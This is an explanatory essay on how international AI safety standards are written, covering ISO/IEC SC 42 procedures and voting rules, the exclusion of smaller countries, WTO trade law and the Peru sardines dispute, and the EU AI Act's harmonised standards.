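# International AI safety standards and the fear of being left out of writing them

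## What is an AI safety standard, and who writes them?

A technical standard is a published document that fixes terms, methods, requirements or processes so that different people can do the same job in the same way and check each other's work. The most established writers of AI standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their definition adds that a standard is "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", and *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) adopts it. An AI safety standard is a technical standard meant to prevent harm from AI systems. It might set out how a company manages risk, how a laboratory tests a model, how an operator reports an incident, or what level of dangerous capability should trigger extra safeguards.

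Standards are voluntary, whereas a law binds everyone within a state's jurisdiction and a treaty binds the states that have joined it. *Technical Standards*, a guide from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), expects a patchwork of principles and standards for AI as a whole rather than a single treaty. Principles are also voluntary, but they are much less specific than standards. Ministers of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A company can agree that AI should be robust and still not know which test to run. A good standard specifies the test, or at least the records that an auditor will want to see.

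A voluntary standard often acquires legal force because legislators write the goal into the law and leave the method to engineers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains how this works under the EU's AI Act. A European standard becomes a harmonised standard once the EU's Official Journal cites it. Authorities then presume that a provider that follows it has met the matching legal duty, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A provider may use another method, but it then has to prove from scratch that the method is good enough. Roberts and Ziosi point out that World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions. A firm can therefore end up following a standard that nobody from its country helped to write.

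### What one standard requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its own AI work. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it. The text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), is 51 pages long.

Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The organisation then sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and assesses how its AI systems could affect it, individuals and societies, and how likely those effects are. It chooses controls for the risks it finds and compares them with a reference list in an annex to check for omissions. It must write a "statement of applicability" that justifies each control it includes or leaves out. A designated manager must approve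 the plan and accept the remaining risk. The organisation also separately assesses how intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies. Internal audits, management reviews and corrective action follow, and then the process repeats.

To conform to the standard, a company that sells a chatbot for medical questions must consider what happens when the answers are wrong, decide how much of that risk to accept, and record what it did about the rest. The standard doesn't require a particular error rate, because its clauses on risk let the company decide what level is acceptable. Much of the wording comes from a template that ISO uses for all its management standards. The template includes a requirement to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, so AI developers must do that too.

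An organisation can have an outside auditor certify its system against ISO/IEC 42001. DQS, which sells such certificates, describes a two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance. A certificate is evidence of a working process, but an organisation with a sound process may still release a dangerous model, so ISO overstates when it advertises the standard as a way to ensure "ethical, transparent, and secure AI use". Certification also doesn't settle a provider's duties in Europe. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, since that presumption depends on citation in the Official Journal.

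### Five kinds of standard

*Different types of standards*, a British guide from the AI Standards Hub, sorts standards by purpose. Most of the examples below come from SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on artificial intelligence.

- Terminology standards fix a shared vocabulary. ISO/IEC 22989 defines the basic concepts of AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 relies on its definitions.
- Process and management standards describe how an organisation should work. ISO/IEC 42001 belongs here, as does ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk.
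- Measurement standards settle metrics and reference points, so that two laboratories reporting the same figure mean the same thing. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists a project on assessing how well machine-learning systems classify data.
- Testing and performance standards set repeatable methods for examining a system, and sometimes the result it must reach. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the use of formal methods, that is, mathematical proof techniques, to assess the robustness of neural networks.
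- Interface standards let products work together. ITU-T Y.3176, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), helps operators to integrate AI into telecommunications networks.

Companies adopt interface standards most readily. Railway companies, for example, will agree on a common gauge without being forced to, because their trains could not otherwise cross borders. Roberts and Ziosi note that AI models have little need to fit together in this way. A safety standard mostly protects people outside the company that pays for it, so companies tend to adopt one only when a regulator, a customer or their own reputation gives them a reason. Roberts and Ziosi's 50 interviews with standards experts support this. The interviewees described low adoption of international AI standards in general, although ISO/IEC 42001 has begun to gain users, including Anthropic.

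The safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, depends mostly on process standards and on measurement and testing standards. Process standards exist, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly address narrow AI, an older kind of system built for one task. They are difficult to apply to general-purpose models because the cycle above begins with a system's intended purpose, and these models have no single purpose. The paper adds that scientists lack a stable consensus on many of the questions a better standard would have to answer, and that some emerging safety practices fit badly with established risk management.

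Testing is in a worse state. A testing standard depends on independent laboratories being able to follow the same instructions and get consistent results, and Bisconti and Galisai list several reasons why this is difficult with AI. The same model can give different outputs to the same input, small changes in the test data can cause large drops in performance, and developers update their models so often that results are soon out of date. They propose redefining reproducibility as the stability of a measured property. For example, a laboratory would check that the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests stays within a stated band when the random seed or the hardware changes, rather than expect identical answers on every run. That seems workable for refusal rates, but it is harder to see how it would help with a capability that nobody yet knows how to measure.

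Thresholds are the least mature part. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Car makers can use ISO 26262 to argue that a vehicle's electronics are safe, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds a lack of relevant standards for the equivalent argument about a frontier model. National practice is also limited. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

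Security standards are further along, because much of AI security is ordinary cybersecurity. *Towards Secure AI*, from the British research centre CETaS, concluded that updates to existing standards could meet many of the challenges, though attacks on AI supply chains and threats from generative AI were new. The European telecommunications body ETSI has since produced EN 304 223, a baseline for AI cybersecurity. It is now an official European Norm, according to Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*.

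Schiff, of Purdue University, analysed more than 500 AI standards and found redundancy and confusion among them. But there is a shortage of standards that would tell a frontier developer which tests to run and when to stop. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that the traditional bodies can supply these, since an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. They propose that standards bodies write down settled, higher-level practice and leave detailed test methods to faster institutions. This is sensible on technical grounds, but it would also move the most consequential choices away from the committees in which every member country has a vote.

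### Who writes them

| Writer | Who may join | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | One national body per country | National bodies, with equal votes |
| ITU | States; companies and other organisations can also join directly | States have the final say |
| IEEE, an engineers' association | Individuals and firms | The individuals or firms that ballot on a draft |
| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies of European countries | Those national bodies |
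| ETSI | Companies, public bodies and research organisations | Its members; European national bodies vote on a European Norm |
| Government institutes | Their own staff; outsiders may comment when invited | The government concerned |
| Frontier developers | Their own staff | The company |

A national body represents a country in ISO or IEC, such as ANSI for the United States, SAC for China or the British Standards Institution (BSI). AI Standards Hub's *Introducing AI standards* describes BSI's mirror committees, which agree a British position and pick the delegates who will defend it abroad. An engineer in Leeds who dislikes an ISO draft therefore has to persuade other British experts first. ANSI runs the secretariat of SC 42, and an American, Wael Diab, chairs it until the end of 2027. In ISO/IEC JTC 1's list from November 2024, the conveners of the five main working groups come from Canada,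 the United States, Ireland, Japan and China.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the standards meant to support the AI Act. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) counted 25 activities under way and 15 published standards, some of them adopted from ISO/IEC. IEEE has no national delegations, and anyone with the expertise can take part, although *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes IEEE participants as disproportionately based in the United States.

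The last two rows of the table list standards only in a loose sense. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, publish guidance and evaluation methods without an international vote. The American National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued a framework for managing AI risk. Industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop frontier models, and MLCommons, which publishes benchmarks, do similar work. According to Roberts and Ziosi, these documents often function much like formal standards.

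Developers also write rules for themselves. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, many agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks from their models (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). METR's list of these frameworks includes those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. A company can change its framework at any time without a vote by outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, notes that legislation now uses them as a point of reference. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* finds that developers grade risk so differently that outsiders struggle to see the overall picture.

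### Three forms of exclusion

A country can be left out of writing these standards because it is barred from the process, admitted but unable to take part, or because the work has moved elsewhere.

Non-European countries cannot vote on CEN and CENELEC standards. A Brazilian company that sells AI systems in the EU will want to follow the harmonised standards, since they offer the simplest way to show that it complies with the AI Act, but Brazil's national body has no vote on them. When JTC 21 adopts an ISO/IEC text, Brazil could have had a say in it earlier, through SC 42, but it has no such opportunity when the Europeans judge the international text inadequate and write their own.

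Membership of SC 42 doesn't guarantee influence either. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that members from the Global South often abstained because they took so little part in the discussions, while Global North countries sent far larger delegations. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. A national body that can spare one expert for a few hours a week has the same voting power as Germany but knows too little to decide how to vote.

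A country can be bypassed even if it has a vote and a competent delegation. Its experts may spend two years in SC 42 agreeing on a text about model evaluation, while a few safety institutes and an industry group decide which tests developers actually run. Roberts and Ziosi judged the links between the standards bodies and the safety institutes to be weak, so the text might have little effect on those tests. They also heard that several leading developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the standards committees, so a delegate there may never meet the engineers whose models the text is supposed to govern.

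## How does a draft become an international standard, and where can a country lose its say?

Every national body in ISO and IEC has one vote, but a country that waits for the vote misses most of the decisions, because by then experts have written the text and the chair has judged which objections still matter. The rules for this process are in the Directives, whose current edition came into force on 5 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). It replaces the separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology (ISO, 2026). JTC 1's subcommittee for AI is SC 42.

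### From proposal to publication

The type of membership a national body chooses in SC 42 matters at almost every stage of a standard's development. Participating members have a duty to vote and contribute, while observing members follow the work without that duty.

| Stage | Who decides, and by what rule | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members: two thirds of those voting must agree, and at least five must promise experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens the ballot |
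| Working draft | Experts in a working group, by consensus | No fixed period |
| Committee draft | The chair, who judges whether members agree | 8 to 16 weeks for each round of comments |
| Enquiry ballot | All national bodies, under two tests explained below | 12 weeks |
| Final ballot | All national bodies, under the same two tests | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the text without another vote | – |

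Suppose a country wants a standard on how companies should report AI incidents. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025) lists a new project on this subject. The country's national body fills in a form, nominates a project leader and attaches a first draft or at least an outline. This gives the country a head start, because everyone else begins by amending its text.

In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of the members that vote for a proposal must also name experts to do the work. A proposal could therefore win by 30 votes to 5 and still fail because too few of its supporters can spare anybody. The proposer may then ask for a further four-week ballot to get more members to commit experts. This requirement is reasonable, since a standard needs authors, but it favours subjects that interest countries with many specialists.

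A working group then writes the text. Participating members appoint its experts, who act in a personal capacity rather than as national delegates. The committee can cap the number of experts per country, but if it doesn't, one country can send eight and another none. The second country's equal vote doesn't help it at this stage, because the working group settles disagreements by discussion rather than by voting.

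The committee draft is the best chance for everyone else to change the content. After each round of comments, the secretariat (the national body that provides the committee's staff) proposes what should happen next. The chair decides whether there is consensus, which means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders judge whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but if they fail, they can record the objection and carry on. A country that still objects can appeal. If it is unclear whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote of participating members may settle the matter.

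The chair can also skip this stage when the working group's experts already agree. That saves months, but a country without an expert in the group then sees the text for the first time at the enquiry ballot.

The enquiry draft goes to all national bodies, including those that have never joined SC 42. They can vote yes or no and send comments, but they can't make a yes conditional on a change. A draft that passes without needing technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the group revises it and the national bodies vote once more, when it is too late for technical changes. ISO and IEC keep comments from that vote for the next revision.

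The four fixed periods in the table total 38 weeks at their default lengths, or 24 weeks if a project skips the committee draft and the final ballot. Drafting and argument take up the rest of the project's time. Once members accept a project, it has 36 months to reach the final ballot, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. If it misses that deadline, ISO or IEC cancels it automatically. A committee may also study an idea for 24 months before anyone formally proposes it, so a standard can take more than six years under these rules.

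### Counting the votes

An enquiry draft or final draft passes only if at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments aren't counted.

Suppose 40 participating members vote on the incident standard, 28 in favour and 12 against. The draft passes the first test with 70% in favour. Ten other national bodies vote, nine in favour and one against. That brings the votes against to 13 of 50, or 26%, so the draft fails even though 37 national bodies voted for it.

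A single vote decides this outcome. If the one opponent among the ten others had abstained, 12 of 49 votes (24.5%) would have been against the draft, and it would have passed. It would also have passed if one of the 13 opponents had sent no technical reasons, because that vote would not have been counted. A government that opposes a draft for political reasons therefore needs an engineer who can explain what is technically wrong with it.

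If only participating members vote, the second test requires 75% of them to be in favour, so any draft that passes it also passes the two-thirds test. The two-thirds test matters only when many other countries vote yes, which lowers the overall share of votes against the draft.

SC 42 had 49 participating and 26 observing members in September 2025. If exactly those 75 national bodies voted, 19 votes against would block a draft, or 17 if all of them came from participating members. No country has a veto, and one with few allies cannot stop a text by voting. Its better option is to change the wording earlier, but it needs people to take part in the drafting.

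Votes are counted differently for projects in joint working groups, which SC 42 shares with committees in other fields, such as health and finance. SC 42 now has more of these than ordinary working groups. According to a summary by the Japanese Standards Association (JSA) of a 2026 resolution of ISO's technical management board, only the participating members of the lead committee count towards the two-thirds test, while those of the partner committee count only towards the limit on votes against. ISO lists the joint group on AI in health informatics under the health informatics committee. If that committee leads a project, a country that participates in SC 42 but not in the health informatics committee can affect the result only by voting against. Countries with small delegations are the most likely to be in that position, because they have too few people to sit on every committee.

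Governments have the final say in ITU, so a state doesn't depend on a national standards institute to speak for it there, but it does need officials who understand the subject. No country votes in IEEE, so Kenya can influence an IEEE standard only through Kenyan engineers and companies.

### Who has a seat, and who holds the posts

The number of national bodies in SC 42 rose by about 15% in the year to September 2025, and more than 800 experts were taking part. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, developing countries make up a third or slightly more of the national bodies. That share includes both kinds of member, so it doesn't show how many developing countries have the stronger vote.

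Observing members receive the documents, send comments and attend meetings, but they cannot vote on proposals or appoint experts to working groups. Outside organisations with the closest form of liaison, category A, cannot vote either, but they can appoint experts and propose projects. ISO lists 25 such organisations for SC 42, including the European Commission, the OECD, IEEE and MLCommons. The OECD has already used its right to propose projects to start one. An observing country can therefore have less influence on the wording than a trade association.

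Under the rules, a national body with observer status can become a participating member at any time by declaring that it intends to take an active part, so counts of members are a poor measure of influence. The World Internet Conference treated participating membership of SC 42 as one sign of readiness in its assessment of 24 countries. It found relatively stable arrangements for setting standards in 16 of them, and for taking part in international mechanisms in 14. But both results combine membership with other facts, such as having national AI standards or hosting conferences. They show little about what a country does as a member, and they don't establish whether membership gives developing countries real influence.

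The 2025 business plan names 19 officers of SC 42 and its groups. These include the partner committees' convenors, who lead the joint groups with SC 42's convenors.

| Country | Posts | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | Chair, committee manager, two convenors |
| Ireland | 4 | Three convenors, one group secretary |
| Japan | 3 | Two convenors, one group secretary |
| United Kingdom | 2 | Both convenors of the joint group on testing |
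| China, Italy, France, Switzerland, Australia, South Africa | 1 each | Convenors |

Ten countries share all the posts. India and Brazil have none, and South Africa is among the ten because of the partner committee for language and terminology, not SC 42. China leads the group on computational approaches, and its share of such posts across the standards bodies is growing. Most surprisingly, Ireland holds as many posts as the United States. A small country can evidently do well if it sends people year after year. Ireland probably also benefits from being rich, speaking English and hosting the European offices of many large technology companies.

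Officers must set aside their national positions, and the chair has no vote and cannot serve as a national delegate. A convenor who openly favoured one country would soon face complaints. But officers also set agendas, decide when a text is ready and suggest how to answer comments. A country that disagrees with the leadership about the next step can force a meeting only if another participating member joins it.

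SC 42's most important post, the chair, will fall vacant at the end of 2027. Wael Diab has held it since the committee's creation and cannot stay on, because nobody may chair the same committee for more than nine years in total. ANSI will nominate his successor because it runs the secretariat, and two thirds of the JTC 1 participating members who vote must approve the choice. The new Directives encourage but don't require secretariats to consider candidates from other countries. The secretariat has no fixed term, so ANSI keeps the role unless it gives it up or persistently fails to do the work.

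Convenors serve terms of up to three years and can be reappointed any number of times, but the committee must now call for other candidates before each reappointment. If more than one person stands, the committee chooses. This change should help a country with a good candidate, although it will still have to find an employer willing to pay for that person's time.

Several interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that some technology firms place experts in the national committees of more than one country. A firm with offices in six countries can argue for the same wording in all six, and its position may then look like agreement among six nations. It is hard to tell how common this is, because many standards bodies publish almost nothing about who proposed a standard or helped write it.

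### What it costs to take part

Time is the largest demand on members. SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025. If each passes through a committee draft, an enquiry ballot and a final ballot within three years, members face about 61 consultations a year, or more than one a week. The true number is probably lower, because technical reports need fewer ballots. For each consultation, a national body should read the draft, consult its experts and agree on a position. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

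A participating member that doesn't vote risks losing its status, though abstaining counts as taking part. The member receives a reminder, and if it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an observer and must wait a year to return. The same can happen to a member that misses two meetings in a row and has no expert in the technical work.

This helps to explain why members from the Global South abstain so often, as the interviewees reported. A national body that has had no time to read a draft can abstain and keep its seat. Abstentions are not counted, so the countries that did read the draft decide the result. The abstaining member remains formally active but has had no effect on the text.

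Travel is a smaller obstacle than it once was. About 250 people attend SC 42's main meetings, half of them online. But the committee's nine meetings with a physical venue up to 2025 were in Beijing, Sunnyvale, Dublin, Tokyo, Berlin, Vienna, Seoul, Versailles and Delhi, with none in Africa or Latin America. People who attend online also miss the informal conversations between sessions and over dinner, where much of the bargaining in any negotiation happens. For the parent committee's meeting in São Paulo in May 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed only one observing member, Brazil's neighbour Peru. One meeting is weak evidence, but it is consistent with distance still keeping people away.

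Language barriers add to the work. ISO and IEC recommend that the groups that edit drafts include one expert fluent in English and another fluent in French. A Vietnamese or Brazilian expert has to argue in a foreign language about whether to use "shall", which marks a requirement in a standard, or "should", which marks a recommendation.

Access to documents is a further barrier. Only committee members can log in to read working papers, and ISO and IEC sell most of the finished standards. A university researcher or small firm outside the process may have to pay to read the rules. The price of one document is trivial for Microsoft, but a start-up often has to buy several to follow one standard, because standards refer to each other.

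Newcomers get some help, but not much. Roberts and Ziosi found few examples of the small, continuing grants that their interviewees thought academics and experts from the Global South needed. ISO, IEC and other bodies offer many training courses, but the interviewees rarely mentioned them as a way to learn the procedure. NIST and Britain's AI Standards Hub have experimented with inviting a wider public to comment on drafts and passing the results to the committees. Some civil society groups doubt that this is worth much, and they seem to have a point, because under the rules above someone who sends a comment from outside isn't present when the working group decides what to do with it.

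### Are the formal bodies too slow for frontier AI?

Critics say that committees cannot keep up with models that change every few months, and SC 42's publication dates partly support them. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, came out 19 months before the standard for the firms that audit companies against it, which followed in July 2025. Until then, those firms had only the general rules for auditing management systems.

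The committee's guidance on unwanted bias appeared in October 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT. It focuses on classification and regression (systems that sort things into groups or predict a number), not on systems that write text, which were by then the main concern. It is only a technical specification, which a committee can publish when it can't yet agree on a full standard.

The plans look slower still. In 2025 the joint group on testing expected to need up to 36 months for its work on machine-learning systems that stay fixed after release, and it put work on systems that keep learning more than five years away. The group on computational approaches also put a "potential AGI related topic" more than five years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Several leading developers hope to build one well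 before then.

Work on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, allows a more direct comparison. SC 42's group on applications planned to identify possible projects on agents within 36 months. By July 2025 government institutes from several countries had already run a joint exercise in testing agents, and in February 2026 their network published points of agreement on automated evaluations, as the World Internet Conference records. A few institutes can run an exercise much more easily than dozens of countries can agree on a standard. Still, a developer that needed a test in 2025 could learn from the exercise but not from the committee.

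Despite these examples, formal bodies may be fast enough for some parts of frontier safety. SC 42 had published 40 documents by September 2025, eight of them in the previous year. Its May 2025 standard on assessing the impact of AI systems describes how to identify and record effects on people, and a new generation of models won't make that obsolete. A standard on incident reporting would also last, because who must report an incident, to whom and with what information changes slowly. That project joined the programme between October 2024 and September 2025, so a 36-month limit counted from that date would require it to reach the final ballot between October 2027 and September 2028, which is late but still useful.

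A test for a newly discovered dangerous capability, however, may be out of date before the enquiry ballot opens. The new time limit does little to help, and it excludes the time that laboratories spend comparing their results. The type of standard that frontier safety most lacks may therefore also take the longest.

The obvious remedy is to go faster, but that makes it harder for countries with small delegations to take part. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that wider participation had already slowed the committees, because newcomers reopened questions on which the regulars had nearly agreed. The regulars find this a nuisance, but it may be the newcomers' first chance to speak, and shorter deadlines leave less room for it. For instance, the Directives now allow an eight-week ballot on proposals, and a national body with one part-time AI expert may need most of that time to understand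 the proposal.

Until now, JTC 1 also had two shortcuts for approving documents that outside organisations had already written, a fast-track procedure and one for publicly available specifications. The new Directives replace both with a single adoption process. Roberts and Ziosi considered the old procedures still too slow for AI and warned that lighter scrutiny could let companies capture the result. A more basic problem is that a country outside the group that wrote the text can vote on it but had no part in the drafting, when its experts could most easily have changed it.

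## What does a country lose when others write the standard?

A country that had no part in writing a standard usually still gains by using it, but less than it would have gained from a standard it chose. In *Global Communications and National Power*, the political scientist Krasner found that states negotiating over broadcasting, telecommunications and remote sensing mainly disagreed about which agreement to choose, rather than failing to reach agreements that would benefit everyone. He explains the results by the states' interests and relative power. Krasner describes these as disputes over points on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which one side can gain only if another loses.

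### A game with two good outcomes

Suppose Japan and Brazil each have a method for testing medical chatbots. Method A suits Japanese laboratories and method B suits Brazilian ones. If both countries use the same method, each can accept the other's results. The table shows what each gains, in arbitrary units, with Japan's number first.

| | Brazil uses A | Brazil uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Japan uses A | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
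| Japan uses B | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

If Japan publishes A first and its companies adopt it, Brazil can get 2 by following or 1 by keeping B, so it follows. Brazil has lost up to 2 units by not writing the standard, because it might have got 4. If it refused to use A, it would lose 1 more. A government that rejects a foreign standard because it had no say in it therefore increases its loss.

Once both countries use standard A, neither gains by switching alone. That makes the agreement easier to keep than a promise not to race, because a developer may profit from cutting its safety work while its rival continues.

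When two countries are equally stubborn about using their own methods, each can end up worse off than if it had followed the other. Suppose neither country knows what the other will do, and each insists on its own method three times out of four. At that rate, neither can improve its expected result by changing its plan. They pick the same method only three times out of eight, and each can expect 1.75 units, less than the 2 that a follower gets.

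Taking part isn't always worth the money either. Each extra percentage point in the chance of B is worth 0.02 units to Brazil, so if sending experts costs 0.5 units, they must raise that chance by more than 25 points. A small delegation is unlikely to do this for a whole standard, but it might change a few clauses, and a compromise worth 3 units to each country would repay the cost twice over. Taking part is also more worthwhile if the same country would otherwise be the follower on every standard.

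The game understates how much an outsider can lose from a bad safety standard and gain from a good one. It assumes that A works in both countries, but a test that misses dangerous answers in Portuguese could be worth less to Brazil than no common test. The game also leaves out that a test that stops a Japanese developer from releasing a dangerous model protects Brazilians whether or not Brazil uses it.

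AI models have little need to be compatible with one another, so most of the penalty for choosing a different standard has to come from law and from customers.

### How trade law gives a standard force

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* creates part of that penalty. Under Article 2.4, members that set mandatory rules for products, called technical regulations, must use relevant international standards as a basis for them if those standards exist or are nearly complete. A member may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate goal, for instance because of the country's climate or a fundamental technological problem.

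Article 2.5 also gives governments an incentive to follow international standards. A regulation that follows one and serves a goal named in the agreement is presumed to create no unnecessary obstacle to trade, although another country can try to prove otherwise. The named goals include human safety and national security, but not fundamental rights, so a government that copies an international standard on discrimination by AI systems may not get the presumption.

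These articles don't require any country to regulate AI or any company to follow a standard. But they make it safer for a government to copy the international text than to write its own. The WTO's *TBT Committee Decisions and Recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017) explains that a government that departs from an international standard must also publish a notice in advance if its rule could significantly affect trade. This gives other countries time to object.

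A great deal therefore depends on what counts as international. In 2000 the WTO committee responsible for the agreement settled on six principles for writing international standards:

- Transparency: anyone affected can see work plans and drafts, and has time to comment.
- Openness: the relevant bodies of all WTO members can take part.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process doesn't favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and it tries to reconcile opposing views.
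- Relevance and effectiveness: the standard answers real regulatory and market needs.
- Coherence: standards bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
- Development: the bodies look for ways to help developing countries take part.

Weiss (2016) concludes that whether a standard is international depends on the process used to write it, not on which body wrote it. He was writing for ASTM, an American standards organisation that competes with ISO and so benefits from this reading. Still, the reading follows naturally from the principles, since none of them names a body.

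A test method that five governments wrote in private would probably not qualify as an international standard, because other WTO members had no chance to take part. In a 2012 ruling on dolphin-safe tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat a standard as international when it came from an organisation that new members could join only by invitation. The five governments could, however, submit their text to ISO and IEC. If the national bodies approved it, it would have a good claim to be international, regardless of who drafted it.

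### How Peru used a standard against Europe

The same rules can protect a weaker state. A European regulation of 1989 reserved the name "sardines" on tins for *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exports a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*. In 1978 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which belongs to the UN's food and health agencies, had adopted an international standard for 21 species, including both of these. The standard reserved plain "sardines" for the European fish and let sellers call the others "X sardines", where X could be a country, a region or a species. Peru could therefore sell its fish as "Peruvian sardines" under the standard, but not under the European regulation.

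Peru took the matter to the WTO on 20 March 2001, according to *Trade Description of Sardines*, a summary by the American trade office (USTR). The WTO's Appellate Body issued its report, *European Communities* (2002), 18 months later. The Europeans argued that their regulation wasn't subject to Article 2.4 because it was older than the WTO agreement, but the Appellate Body held that the article covers any regulation still in force.

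The Europeans also argued that only standards adopted by consensus count, and that the one Peru relied on might not have been. The Appellate Body found that the agreement doesn't require consensus, and added that nobody had shown that Codex adopted the standard without it. The standard also reserved the plain name for the Europeans' fish, but this didn't help them because they had banned the names it allowed for everyone else's.

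The remaining argument was that the standard was unsuitable for protecting consumers, who might mistake Peruvian fish for the European kind. Peru won the case. According to a summary of the ruling by InforMEA, a UN-backed information service on environmental law, nobody had shown that most consumers in most European countries had always connected the word only with the European species.

Peru couldn't match Europe's market power, but it could point to a published standard that Europe was supposed to follow. A small country has a similar interest in AI standards, even ones it did little to write, because they limit what larger markets can demand of its exporters. It loses that protection if the most important safety tests exist only in a closed group's documents, which can influence companies without counting as international standards.

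Two parts of the ruling are less favorable to countries that stay outside the drafting. The agreement requires no consensus, so a standard can be used against a country that voted against it. Article 2.4 also covers laws already in force, so a government that regulated AI early may later have to defend its law against an international standard that didn't exist when the law was passed. Such a government would benefit from taking part while SC 42 writes that standard.

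Peru's success would also be harder to repeat now. The Appellate Body stopped hearing cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments, and several losing governments have since lodged appeals that nobody can hear. For less money than a formal dispute, any WTO member can still raise a "specific trade concern" about another member's planned or existing rule in the committee on technical barriers. This encourages the other member to explain the rule but can't force it to make changes.

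The agreement also has a large gap for AI. An explanatory note quoted in the sardines report limits it to products and the ways of producing them, not services. A surgical robot is clearly a product, but a subscription chatbot that runs on the developer's servers looks much more like a service, which a separate WTO agreement covers. People use many frontier models this way, so Article 2.4 may not apply to the systems that concern safety researchers most. It is also debatable whether the agreement covers a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how a company organises its work.

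### The European route

The EU's AI Act doesn't have this gap. Hennessy and Mügge explain in *European standardization in flux* that the Act applies to every provider that puts a high-risk AI system into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based.

A Brazilian company that sells recruitment software in Europe will therefore have to follow the harmonised standard, justify its own method or leave the market. Justifying its own method resembles the "1, 1" outcome in the game, because the company pays to defend a method that its European competitors don't use. A large developer can afford the lawyers and engineers for this, but a firm with 20 employees will probably follow the standard.

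Outsiders have some indirect influence through SC 42 because, as Hennessy and Mügge note, special agreements give ISO and IEC priority in the development of harmonised standards. But the European Commission also influences those standards. It admits that it has intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways, and it has taken an active part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. It can also attach conditions to its support for a standards body or withdraw that support. A country that wins an argument in SC 42 could therefore still lose it in Brussels.

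Hennessy and Mügge think such intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standards, although the Commission is in a difficult position because it will have to answer for rules that private experts wrote. They draw on documents, observation and ten interviews. Most interviewees would talk freely only off the record, so readers can't check all of their account.

In their June 2026 article, Hennessy and Mügge still described the standards for high-risk systems as "yet to be detailed". An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Until the Official Journal cites the relevant standards, no company can use the shortcut they provide, whether it is in Munich or São Paulo. The postponement gives foreign companies more time to prepare, but they can't yet know exactly what the standards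 will require.

Definitions may matter more in the long run than the cost of market access. As Hennessy and Mügge point out, standards carry political weight when they turn ideas such as automated discrimination or system safety into something an engineer can measure. A test for discrimination, for example, has to specify which groups to compare. European experts might include sex, age and ethnic origin but overlook caste. An Indian developer could pass their test with a system that discriminates against Indian applicants by caste. If India adopted the same test to help its exporters, its own standard would miss caste discrimination too. India could add its own requirement, but its developers would have to pass two tests.

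### Certificates, purchasing and patents

Certification costs can change the result of the game. Suppose Brazil has so few qualified auditors that proving compliance with A costs its companies 1.5 units. Their gain from A falls from 2 to 0.5, less than the 1 they get from staying with B. Brazil then suffers both losses, even though nobody has barred it from using A. Such a country could benefit more from local auditors whose certificates foreign regulators accept than from another seat on a drafting committee.

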